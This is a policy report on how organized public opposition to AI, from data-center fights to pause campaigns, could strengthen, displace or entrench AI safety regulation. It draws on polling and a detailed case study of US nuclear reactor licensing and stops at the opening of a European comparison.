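# How organized public opposition to AI could shape safety regulation

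## Who opposes AI, and how opposition can change regulation

Organized opposition to artificial intelligence consists of groups that campaign, sue, vote or protest against AI or its deployment. In the United States, it became a force in elections and local government during 2026. Some members object to a data center near their homes, some to the loss of paid work, and some to the attempt to build machines more capable than people.

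Governments have meanwhile begun to write rules about AI's gravest dangers. Safety oversight means binding rules and public bodies meant to prevent severe harm from AI itself, through testing, audits, incident reports and powers to stop a system. It applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Opposition might make this oversight stricter, but it might also draw lawmakers toward other problems or leave the largest companies with fewer competitors.

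### The strands of opposition

Local groups fight data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, because of the electricity, water and land they require. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists temporary halts to construction in San Francisco, New York State, Thailand, and Hamilton, Ontario.

Campaigns to pause AI development, such as PauseAI, want governments to stop developers from training more capable models until they can show that the models are safe. The campaigns' best-known text is an open letter from March 2023 that called for laboratories to stop for six months.

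Unions and creative workers oppose the use of AI to replace them or copy their work. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in the contract that ended their 2023 strike, and authors have sued developers for training models on their books.

Election committees raise money for candidates who favor AI rules. Public First, which two former members of Congress founded in 2025, competes with Leading the Future, a committee that AI investors and executives fund.

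These groups can ally, but a victory for one does not necessarily help another. For example, residents who block a data center do not create a requirement to test any model for safety.

### What the polls measure

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked Americans whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share of adults who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 42% to 55% between 2023 and 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

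Jobs and personal data are the most common worries. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) put the share at 79% over the next ten years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure and 63% think AI is advancing too quickly. Overall opinion is milder than these figures suggest. Gallup found that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023, while 52% think it does equal amounts of harm and good.

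Most Americans also want more regulation. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% answered "too little", including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, and 8% answered "too much". Responses were less one-sided in a 2025 survey that asked a different question, reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026): 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 27% thought it would go too far. About a third were not sure, while very few gave that answer in the Annenberg survey, which probably explains part of the difference.

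Support is higher still for particular safety measures. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% favored compulsory disclosure of safety-test results, 89% favored independent review before the most powerful systems are released, and 80% favored a federal power to block a risky system. In a September 2025 Gallup survey cited by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute argues for regulation, so its question wording deserves some caution, but the second result is unfavorable to campaigns for a pause.

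Most Americans also doubt their government's ability to regulate AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. In the international survey that Stanford HAI reports, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54%, and this was the lowest share in any country surveyed.

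Few Americans name AI when asked an open question about which issue matters most. In July 2026, Pew asked people which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, and 2% named technology or AI, while 27% named an economic issue (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, which runs to September 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers and technology, a category wider than AI, while 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living. In a January poll, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional staff put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

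Results differ when pollsters ask about AI directly. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Both results can be true because people hold views they seldom bring up. A legislator can ignore such a majority at little risk, because few of these voters will base their vote on the issue.

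Giving a pollster an unfavorable answer about AI takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to act. An organized group, by contrast, has members who attend meetings, money for lawyers, and a demand that officials can grant or refuse. Opinion in Pew's surveys has been flat since 2023, so a general decline in opinion alone is unlikely to have produced the protests and construction bans of 2026.

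Unorganized public opposition may still have some effect. The forum essay *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that hostile opinion encourages whistleblowers and officials to act, pushes companies into promises that critics can later quote back at them, and adds a risk of local or state regulation that companies must plan for. The essay supports these claims with analogies to oil companies and health care law rather than evidence about AI, and its author concedes that the main obstacle is the low priority the public gives to AI. A reader replied that many people who dislike AI regard superhuman AI as an invention of the companies' marketing. These opponents have no reason to ask for safety oversight.

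### Routes from opposition to rules

A movement's success depends partly on its political opportunity structure, the features of a political system that determine how easily the movement can influence or block decisions. Movements repeatedly use five routes to influence regulation.

Hearings and courts give opponents a formal right to an answer. Under a licensing system, the law forbids an activity until a public authority approves it. A hearing on the application may admit intervenors, people or groups who can contest it as parties. Courts allow a similar challenge after the fact. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) follows one such case, K.W. v. Armstrong, over 14 years. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and refused to disclose it, claiming it was a trade secret. The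 plaintiffs shifted from disputing the formula's accuracy to arguing that the state had denied them any meaningful chance to contest cuts to their budgets. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula, but Idaho had still not fully complied by 2026.

A legislature can also redesign an agency by separating the office that promotes an industry from the one that polices it, changing who appoints the commissioners, or giving the regulator its own inspectors. These changes affect the agency's later decisions, including those that protesters don't hear about.

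Public opposition can influence politicians by making them fear losing an election, as well as by voting them out. AI is not firmly tied to either party, and Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agree with neither party on AI policy. A candidate can therefore take up the issue without breaking with their party's voters, though AI's low priority among voters limits the electoral benefit.

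Opponents can put pressure on buyers and retailers without changing the law. If a supermarket, hospital or school district refuses a product, its maker loses that market even if the product is legal. The National Eating Disorders Association shut down a wellness chatbot in the same year that users complained of harmful advice. Pi and colleagues record several such quick reversals in organizations that had a cheap alternative.

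Delay raises a builder's costs even when opponents lose the argument. During a lawsuit or a moratorium (a temporary ban on building, approving or developing something), the builder keeps paying interest on money it has already spent. At 8% interest a year, a two-year delay adds about $166 million to the cost of $1 billion invested in an unfinished site. The builder may then accept conditions, give up, or move the project to a place with less resistance or weaker rules (relocation).

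Pi and colleagues compared 43 disputes over AI to see why some opponents succeeded and others failed. Opponents did best when the harm was tangible and traceable to a particular institution, the institution had an alternative, and somebody could enforce the result. Strength in one respect did not make up for weakness in another. In 2020, British students forced the withdrawal of an exam-grading algorithm. The 2023 pause letter was widely publicized but had minimal effect, because the harms lay in the future and the demand conflicted with the commercial direction of a whole industry. Campaigns for safety oversight also face the first of these problems, since oversight is meant to prevent harms that have mostly not yet happened. Pi and colleagues chose well-publicized and varied cases, so their study cannot show how often opposition succeeds.

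### Three outcomes, and what would count as evidence

Opposition strengthens regulation when it makes safety oversight stricter, better enforced or more independent. The text of a new law is some evidence of this, but inspections, penalties, refused approvals and systems actually stopped are stronger evidence, as is a regulator whose staff and budget do not depend on the companies. The Idaho case shows why a formal victory should not be counted as a change in practice.

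Displacement occurs when opposition produces rules on other harms, such as power bills or land use, instead of safety oversight. If a legislature passes both a data center law and a model-testing law in the same session, no displacement has occurred. Evidence of displacement would be a safety bill that lost its sponsors, hearing time or supporters to another cause, or an agency that moved staff away from safety work.

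Luccioni and LaCroix fear a diversion in the opposite direction. They argue that alarm about "AI" as a single autonomous force distracts from the concrete harms of particular systems and flatters companies by implying that their products are powerful enough to destroy civilization. They add that policy for "AI" must fail because the word names no unified class of technologies. That conclusion is too strong, because a statute can define its target by, for example, the computing power used in training, without settling what intelligence is. Their first claim is harder to dismiss, but it is an argument about language and incentives. Showing diversion in either direction would require a record of how legislatures used their time.

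Entrenchment occurs when the rules that follow opposition favor large established firms over smaller or newer ones. The useful evidence is compliance cost as a share of sales, the number of firms that enter or leave the market, and market shares before and after the rule. Market concentration alone is weak evidence, because patents or the price of computing power can cause it without any regulation.

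Opposition may also have no lasting effect, or a later government may undo what it won. The federal government can undo a state's rule through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. In May 2025 Congress was considering a bill to suspend enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). The outcomes of opposition can also occur together. For example, a strict licensing requirement could make models safer and keep new companies out of the market.

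### How firms profit from rules

Two ideas from the economics of regulation, both from 1983, explain why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called the first "raising rivals' costs". A rule that burdens a firm's competitors, or drives some of them out, can raise the market price. If the price rises by more than the firm's own cost per unit, the firm earns more on the same sales.

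Compliance costs favor large firms because a firm must pay them whatever its sales. If testing, documentation and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $50 million in sales spends 40%. An exemption for small firms can remove or reverse this disadvantage, so whether a rule favors large firms depends more on its details than on its strictness.

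The second idea, "bootleggers and Baptists", comes from Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in the federal government. Laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists publicly supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they faced no legal competition that day. Politicians could help both groups while citing only the Baptists' arguments, and the two groups did not need to meet or approve of each other.

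The idea is most useful for explaining the form a rule takes. Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 led to a requirement that new coal-fired power plants install scrubbers, devices that remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, while eastern producers of high-sulfur coal wanted scrubbers in particular because requiring them took away much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

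Verasight found that 43% of people think industry-drafted AI regulations are designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% think they are designed mainly to protect the public. But a rule that profits a company may still be useful. The warning sign is a provision that burdens rivals without improving safety.

### The problem of cause

A rule that follows a protest may have another cause. Accidents, price changes and protests often occur together, and each can move a government without the others. A trigger event, which is an accident, scandal or disclosure that suddenly raises public attention to a risk, can lead people to protest and legislators to start work on a law in the same week. The protest then precedes the law without having caused it. Similarly, if interest rates rise while opponents are challenging a project in court, the company may cancel it because it can no longer afford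 it, and the opponents may wrongly get the credit.

Brookings predicted that AI abuses would accumulate, the public would demand action, and policymakers would respond with new rules. Even if that happened, it would be unclear whether the abuses alone would have been enough to bring about the rules. It is equally hard to tell why Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access to its chats. Pi and colleagues report that the company faced press scrutiny, pressure from regulators and a coordinated set of lawsuits, all before any court had decided an individual claim. Regulation can also make opposition more visible, for example when a new licensing procedure gives opponents a hearing to attend.

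Several kinds of evidence can help show how much organized opposition changed a regulation. The opposition deserves less credit if costs were already rising or a bill was already moving before it organized, and more if the final rule contains a demand that only the opponents had made. Records of why officials acted are also valuable, though officials have reasons to flatter voters. Comparing places is often the best test available. If two countries experience the same accident or fall in prices but only one has a strong movement, the difference in their rules is some evidence of the movement's effect. But countries also differ in other ways, and opposition may matter only when an event draws attention to the issue and the movement already has a demand ready.

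## Nuclear power licensing in the United States

Nuclear power in the United States developed under a licensing system that let opponents formally take part in decisions about each plant. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, and a national movement against nuclear power formed in the late 1960s and 1970s. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) counts 237 reactors that utilities planned after 1953, 108 of which they cancelled. The movement lengthened licensing and helped make the regulator more independent. Its part in the cancellations is harder to establish, because changes in electricity demand, interest rates and construction costs also made reactors less attractive to utilities in the same years.

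### The two-step license

A utility needed two approvals from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A construction permit allowed the utility to build a reactor at a chosen site. An operating license, which the AEC granted when the plant was nearly complete, allowed it to load fuel and produce power. The two steps suited a technology that was still changing, because a utility could start building before much of the design was decided and the AEC's staff would settle the remaining safety questions during construction. But an objection to the operating license came after the utility had spent most of the money for the plant.

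Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979) describes the steps in licensing a nuclear plant. Agency staff reviewed the plant's safety and environmental effects, and government lawyers checked for antitrust problems. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, did its own safety review. A licensing board then held a public hearing, which the law required for every construction permit. From 1962, an operating license needed a hearing only if somebody asked for one. The losing side could appeal within the agency and then go to the federal courts.

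The first organized opponents wanted to keep reactors away from particular places. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 7* (Davis, 2019) reprints a history drafted by the AEC in 1973 that traces this resistance to about 1962 and three proposed plants, at Ravenswood in New York City and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California. Opponents at Bodega Bay first asked for the headland to become a park. When that failed, they raised the danger of earthquakes, and the AEC's staff reported that it could not find the site safe. Pacific Gas & Electric withdrew its application in 1964. Piazza and Perretti recount that the company later gave up another scenic site, Nipomo Dunes, in return for the Sierra Club's support for reactors at Diablo Canyon, where it eventually built two.

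### Intervenors in practice

Anyone with an interest in a plant could petition to become an intervenor, but participating fully required lawyers and expert witnesses and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 1974, a group without a lawyer contested Duke Power's Catawba plant and asked the licensing board to accept articles from technical journals as established fact. The board refused, and the group could not present any of its evidence on radiation.

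Boards also limited what intervenors could argue. They heard claims that a plant broke a regulation, but seldom claims that the regulation was too weak, because that question affected every reactor and belonged in a separate proceeding. One petition against Duke Power's McGuire plant listed 223 issues, and the board admitted about a dozen.

Cohen studied 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. Intervenors contested 82% of the 92 cases that ended before 1977, and well-funded groups took part in a third of them. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) calculates from Cohen's tables that boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 objections about safety or the environment, and that only four objections won a major concession.

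Objections that failed could still take up a lot of time. Cohen used a regression that controlled for the year of application. She estimated that reviews took 11.2 months longer when intervenors raised the risk of accidents, 7.1 months longer when they raised quality control, evacuation or security, and 6.4 months longer when they challenged the form of the environmental review. Procedural complaints, which almost every well-funded group made, did not lengthen reviews. She concluded that permits were late mainly because the agency's own staff was unsure about reactor safety, and that legal obstruction explained little of the delay. Her estimates support this conclusion, but they do not show that intervenors created the staff's doubts, because intervenors may have raised accident risks most often at plants that already worried the staff.

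Intervenors sometimes found problems the agency had missed. An AEC appeal board wrote in 1974 that an intervenor had been the first to raise many of the substantial issues before it. At Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, opponents forced the AEC to consider whether saving energy could make the plant unnecessary. The board approved the plant anyway, and shortly afterwards the utility postponed it by a year because electricity demand had fallen short of its forecast.

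### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the Atomic Energy Commission

Opponents achieved more when they changed the rules for all reactors. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, but the AEC relied heavily on reports from utilities and other agencies. A local group fighting the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued. In July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to prepare its own environmental impact statement and consider all of a plant's environmental effects, including the hot water it discharged.

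The AEC chose not to appeal. That October, James Schlesinger, an economist whom President Nixon had just made its chairman, told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its political battles for it. Licensing stopped for 18 months while the staff wrote new procedures. Benson finds that construction permits issued before the ruling took 14 months on average, while those with applications pending at the time took 40. The ruling explains only part of the increase, because reviews had started to lengthen in the late 1960s and the agency was receiving many more applications. In 1972, Congress reacted against the ruling. Fearing power shortages, it gave the AEC authority for about a year to issue temporary operating licenses without an environmental review.

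In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency core cooling systems, which keep a reactor's fuel from overheating in an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that began among faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had publicly criticized the AEC's standards for these systems. An alliance of 60 citizen groups took part in the hearings, along with three states, several utilities and the four main reactor manufacturers. The hearings produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony over 18 months. Activists accused the AEC of suppressing information and intimidating staff who disagreed with it.

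The AEC then adopted new criteria and, unusually, applied them to reactors that already had licenses. Consolidated Edison shut its Indian Point 1 reactor in New York because it did not want to pay for a new cooling system. This is the clearest American case of public opposition strengthening safety regulation, since the opponents' demand concerned severe accidents and the agency enforced the new criteria on working plants.

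The hearings also damaged the AEC's reputation and added to the case for dividing it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a long-standing ally of the industry, and gave its work to committees with fewer industry supporters. Opponents contributed to the division of the AEC, but so did the oil embargo of 1973. Presidents Nixon and Ford wanted one agency to run all federal energy research, much of which was inside the AEC.

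The Calvert Cliffs ruling might have caused displacement by moving staff from accident safety to environmental paperwork. There is some sign of this in the backlog of the early 1970s, when the AEC had to write environmental reviews for plants it had already licensed, but the displacement didn't last. Cohen found that, in applications from 1972, the staff handled environmental questions fairly efficiently and had much more trouble with questions about accidents.

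### Seabrook, Three Mile Island and Shoreham

In 1976 the NRC issued a construction permit for two reactors at Seabrook, New Hampshire, despite opposition throughout New England. Opponents formed the Clamshell Alliance and turned to mass trespass. About 2,000 people joined a demonstration at the site in 1977, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them. Some of the alliance's founders came from Montague, Massachusetts, where a farmer named Sam Lovejoy had sabotaged a weather tower at the site of a proposed plant in 1974. The utility postponed the Montague plant indefinitely in 1975.

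Piazza and Perretti tested whether victories like Montague usually lead to more protest. They used 341 antinuclear protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1960 and 1995, and examined counties within 100 miles of a planned reactor. Each cancelled reactor nearby was associated with about 27% more antinuclear protest, and each completed reactor with 14% less. Completed reactors were also associated with 2.3% more protest about other causes, possibly because some defeated activists had moved to those causes. Piazza and Perretti argue that winning raises activists' hopes and brings them supporters.

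The study compares each county with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between places. It cannot rule out that a growing local movement both pushed a utility to cancel and went on protesting afterwards. Protests were also rare, with at most 341 among 58,734 yearly observations of counties, so a 27% increase amounts to few events. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that conceding to opponents will quiet them.

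On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident triggered a peak in antinuclear protest, and the NRC stopped issuing licenses until February 1980 while its staff looked for causes. Later in 1980, the NRC required workable emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant. These plans normally depended on local police, schools and hospitals, so a state or county could now obstruct an operating license by refusing to help.

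Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, shows how effective that refusal could be. When the Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966, it expected it to cost about $75 million, but it eventually spent more than $5 billion. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that residents could not evacuate safely and withdrew from emergency planning, with the state government's support. The NRC responded in 1987 by changing its rule so that it could consider a plan the utility had written without local cooperation, and in 1989 it licensed Shoreham to run at full power. By then the company had agreed to hand the plant to the state for $1 in a settlement that allowed it to raise its electricity rates, and the reactor never ran commercially.

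The same rule change helped the Seabrook plant, near the Massachusetts border, where Massachusetts had refused to plan an evacuation. One of Seabrook's two reactors began operating in 1990. The plant's owners had abandoned the other, and the utility that led the project had gone bankrupt in 1988. New York, unlike Massachusetts, had power over the owner of its disputed plant because it set the company's rates. Neither dispute made the federal safety rules stricter. Local governments blocked one finished reactor and delayed another, and the NRC reduced their power to do so again.

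### Effects on safety

Benson's study is the most direct attempt to test whether slower licensing led to safer reactors. Benson collected the reports that utilities must file with the NRC after events such as a safety system failure or an unexpected shutdown. His data cover 115 reactors from 1984, when the NRC made the reporting criteria uniform, to 2020. He compared reactors in the same month and year, controlling for their age and size, their builders' experience, their state's politics and reports from similar reactors.

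Reactors that spent 1% longer in review for an operating license filed about 0.4% fewer reports a month. Reviews averaged 21 months for operating licenses that the AEC issued before Calvert Cliffs and 82 months for applications filed afterwards, 3.9 times as long. An increase of that size goes with about 42% fewer reports (3.9 to the power −0.4 is about 0.58). In alternative versions of the model, the estimated exponent ranged from −0.27 to −0.51.

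Benson says his methods do not establish cause, although he also writes that the result suggests tighter regulation improved safety. The main problem is that review time is a poor measure of scrutiny. The agency timed its decision to match the end of construction, so a utility that ran short of money and slowed construction also lengthened its review. The estimate was −0.40 after controlling for construction cost and total building time, which is reassuring but doesn't remove the problem. The sample also leaves out every reactor that never operated. If utilities were more likely to abandon badly built plants during long reviews, the reactors that made it through those reviews would look safer even if the reviews had not improved safety.

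The reports mostly describe minor events, so fewer reports do not necessarily mean a lower risk of a meltdown. Much larger changes also came after licensing. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, which must reflect changes in how utilities ran their plants and reported events.

Benson also found that licensing reviews took 9% to 10% longer when a state government filed one standard deviation more documents, and that liberal states became especially active after Calvert Cliffs. But neither these filings nor the time spent on a construction permit had a detectable relationship with later safety. Benson suspects that states opposed plants because of their location and said little about their engineering. His method also cannot detect improvements that applied to every reactor at once, such as the new criteria for core cooling. The evidence therefore gives little reason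 to think that contesting a particular plant made it safer, and it does not show how much the general rules improved safety.

### Costs and cancellations

The federal Energy Information Administration reported in 1986 that 75 US reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Delays to construction permits can explain only a little of this increase. According to Cohen, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each month of delay added about a third of 1% to construction costs, and her own estimate was over two-thirds of 1%. At those rates, the 11-month delay associated with an objection about accidents would have added between 4% and 8%.

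Delays near the end of construction were much more expensive because the utility was paying interest on almost the whole plant. New requirements could also force builders to redo finished work. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) broke costs down by component. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from items outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Some of the extra supervision may have been a response to regulation, so the study does not fully separate the cost of regulation from the cost of bad management.

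Berndt and Aldrich's 2016 study of attempts to site reactors between 1954 and 1996 is titled *Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?*, which contrasts public opposition with the gradual tightening of rules. The two explanations overlap. For example, opponents helped bring about stricter criteria for core cooling, so opposition is partly responsible for the costs of those criteria, even at plants where nobody protested.

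The timing of applications suggests that economic conditions did more than protest to end the boom. Construction permit reviews were longest for applications filed in 1970, averaging 38 months, and fell to an average of 27 months for those filed in 1973. Utilities kept applying during this period. Cohen lists 40 applications in 1974, the most in any year she covers, followed by 9 in 1975, 4 in 1976 and 1 in 1977. The collapse came four years after Calvert Cliffs, before the mass arrests at Seabrook and well before Three Mile Island.

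Demand for electricity had changed. It had been doubling every decade, or growing about 7% a year, and utilities planned reactors ten to twelve years ahead. After the 1973 oil embargo, demand grew more slowly than they had forecast. If it grew by 3% a year instead of 7%, a utility would need only about a third of the additional supply it had planned for ten years later. Interest rates then rose, and the prime rate, the benchmark for bank loans to businesses, passed 20% in 1980. These changes affected reactors more than other power plants because reactors took longer to build and more of their cost came before they produced any electricity to sell.

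The Hartsville plant in Tennessee shows that these pressures could end a project even without opposition. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, applied for a permit in 1974, and no private intervenors contested the application. The permit took 32 months, and federal auditors attributed about seven of them to unnecessary delay, including late paperwork and a temporary stop to licensing after a court decision in another case. By 1984 the company had cancelled all four reactors because it no longer expected to need the power.

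Opposition did harm projects that were already weak. A lawsuit cost more when interest rates were high, and a state commission could refuse to let a utility recover its losses from customers. Benson cites a 2021 study by Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza, which found that state commissions allowed lower returns to utilities whose plants had attracted protests. American opponents also had more venues for obstructing a project than opponents in some other countries, a difference central to the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt's comparison of antinuclear movements. The evidence best supports the view that opposition decided some close cases, such as Shoreham, but that falling demand and rising costs would have ended many of the other projects anyway.

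### Research money and reactor suppliers

The federal government stopped supporting development of the light-water reactor, the standard American design, before most of the opposition began. These reactors use ordinary water to cool their fuel. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build one in New Jersey without a subsidy, and the government considered its work complete. Cohen reports that the government spent nothing on developing them between 1966 and 1976. It then started a small program, which received $48.9 million in 1977. The NRC had another $95 million in 1979 for research to check the safety of reactor components.

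Most of the remaining money went to advanced designs, especially the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. Opponents had some influence on the breeder program. In 1973 an organization of scientists won a court ruling that the AEC must assess the environmental effects of the entire program. But President Carter turned against it in 1977 mainly because breeders produce plutonium, which other countries could use in weapons. Congress stopped funding the main demonstration plant in 1983, after its expected cost had risen to several billion dollars and cheap uranium had weakened the case for it. By 1998 federal spending on research into new reactors was close to zero. The loss of customers and the fear of nuclear weapons started this decline at least as much as protest did.

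Cohen argued that slow and unpredictable licensing reviews made private companies less willing to invest in new designs, because they expected fewer sales. An unfamiliar design could also take longer to approve. The gas-cooled Fort St. Vrain reactor in Colorado waited 23 months for its construction permit, when the average for that year was 13. Utilities responded by seeking permits for several identical reactors at once, even if they did not plan to finish the last one for more than a decade. But suppliers did have a reason to invent better safety devices, because the NRC might require every plant to install them.

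Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering supplied nearly all American light-water reactors. The market was difficult to enter even before the movement grew. In the 1960s, manufacturers sold complete plants at fixed prices to win customers, and may have lost as much as $1 billion on them. After orders stopped, Babcock & Wilcox quit selling large reactors, and Combustion Engineering's nuclear business went to a Swiss-Swedish company and then, in 2000, to Westinghouse, leaving only Westinghouse and General Electric of the original four.

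Reactor supply became concentrated in fewer companies, but this did little to entrench the survivors. They gained no protected market because there were almost no sales to protect, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Strict licensing did favor light-water reactors over unfamiliar designs, but it kept competitors out much less directly than the cost of approval kept small firms out of the market for genetically modified seeds. Opposition contributed to the loss of suppliers only to the extent that it helped reduce orders.

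### Looser rules and AI's demand for power

In 1989 the NRC created a combined license, which authorizes a company to build a reactor and then run it. Opponents must raise most of their objections before construction, and can get another hearing at the end only if they show that the finished plant probably does not meet the license's conditions. The change removed the stage at which Shoreham had become stuck. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first to open under a combined license, still cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late.

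Congress went further in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which large majorities in both parties supported. For certain applications, it requires the NRC to complete its review within 18 months of accepting the application, finish any hearings within two years and decide within 25 months, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to complete licensing within 12 to 18 months, or faster, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

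AI was one reason for the hurry. The executive order lists it among the industries that nuclear power could supply, and technology companies had begun seeking power for their data centers. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, so that the owner could restart it. Supporters of the ADVANCE Act also wanted to reduce carbon emissions and to compete with Russia and China in selling reactors. AI strengthened this existing campaign by reviving the expectation of rapidly growing electricity demand, which the industry had lost in the 1970s.

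The NRC rewrote many of its rules in 2026, starting with the hearing that the law requires for a new reactor even if nobody objects. In April, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (NRC, 2026) gave the agency more freedom over how to hold this hearing. The agency later moved the hearing from the end of the staff's review to an early stage, when it expects public input to be more useful (Exchange Monitor, 2026). But an early hearing can no longer check the staff's finished work.

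In July the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. A rule from October lets companies use test results from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorized. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

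Intervenors lose most from the new rule on contested hearings. In March the NRC proposed to finish these hearings within 8 to 14 months, which it estimated would save $51.7 million over five years (Orrick, *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings*, 2026). Under the final version, from October 30, the agency aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. A hearing will begin soon after the agency admits an objection, without waiting for the staff to complete its technical review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

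The NRC says that it has not lowered its safety standards, and running a hearing alongside a review can save months without making the review less thorough. But intervenors will have to prepare their case earlier, when less of the staff's analysis is available. Cohen warned in 1979 that streamlining could threaten safety, because the long delays she studied came from real uncertainty about accidents. Her warning applies more strongly to the novel designs that the new rules are partly meant to encourage than to light-water reactors, which the NRC has regulated for half a century.

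The agency's independence has also weakened. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. On November 12, 2026, the NRC announced that it would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviewing new designs and especially important safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee had given applications a second safety review whether or not anyone opposed them. When a company proposes a familiar design in a place without organized opponents, the NRC's staff may now be the only experts outside the company who examine the plant closely before it is built.

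## Nuclear power in France, West Germany and Sweden

Movements against nuclear power grew in Western Europe during the 1970s. They used much the same arguments and tactics as the American movement, but their results varied widely by country. France built nearly all the reactors it had planned. West Germany stopped issuing construction licenses for five years, and reunified Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Sweden promised in 1980 to give up nuclear power by 2010, yet it still runs six reactors. The 1973 oil crisis and the 1986 Chernobyl accident affected all three countries, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of protest from the effect of the political system.

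### Openness and capacity

The best-known explanation is in Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares these three countries with the United States. Kitschelt divides a political opportunity structure into openness and capacity. Openness is how easily new demands reach decision-makers. It is greater where there are many parties, the legislature can defy the government, and interest groups have regular contact with officials. Capacity is the state's ability to carry out its policies. It is greater where power is centralized, the government controls the industry concerned, and courts seldom interfere.

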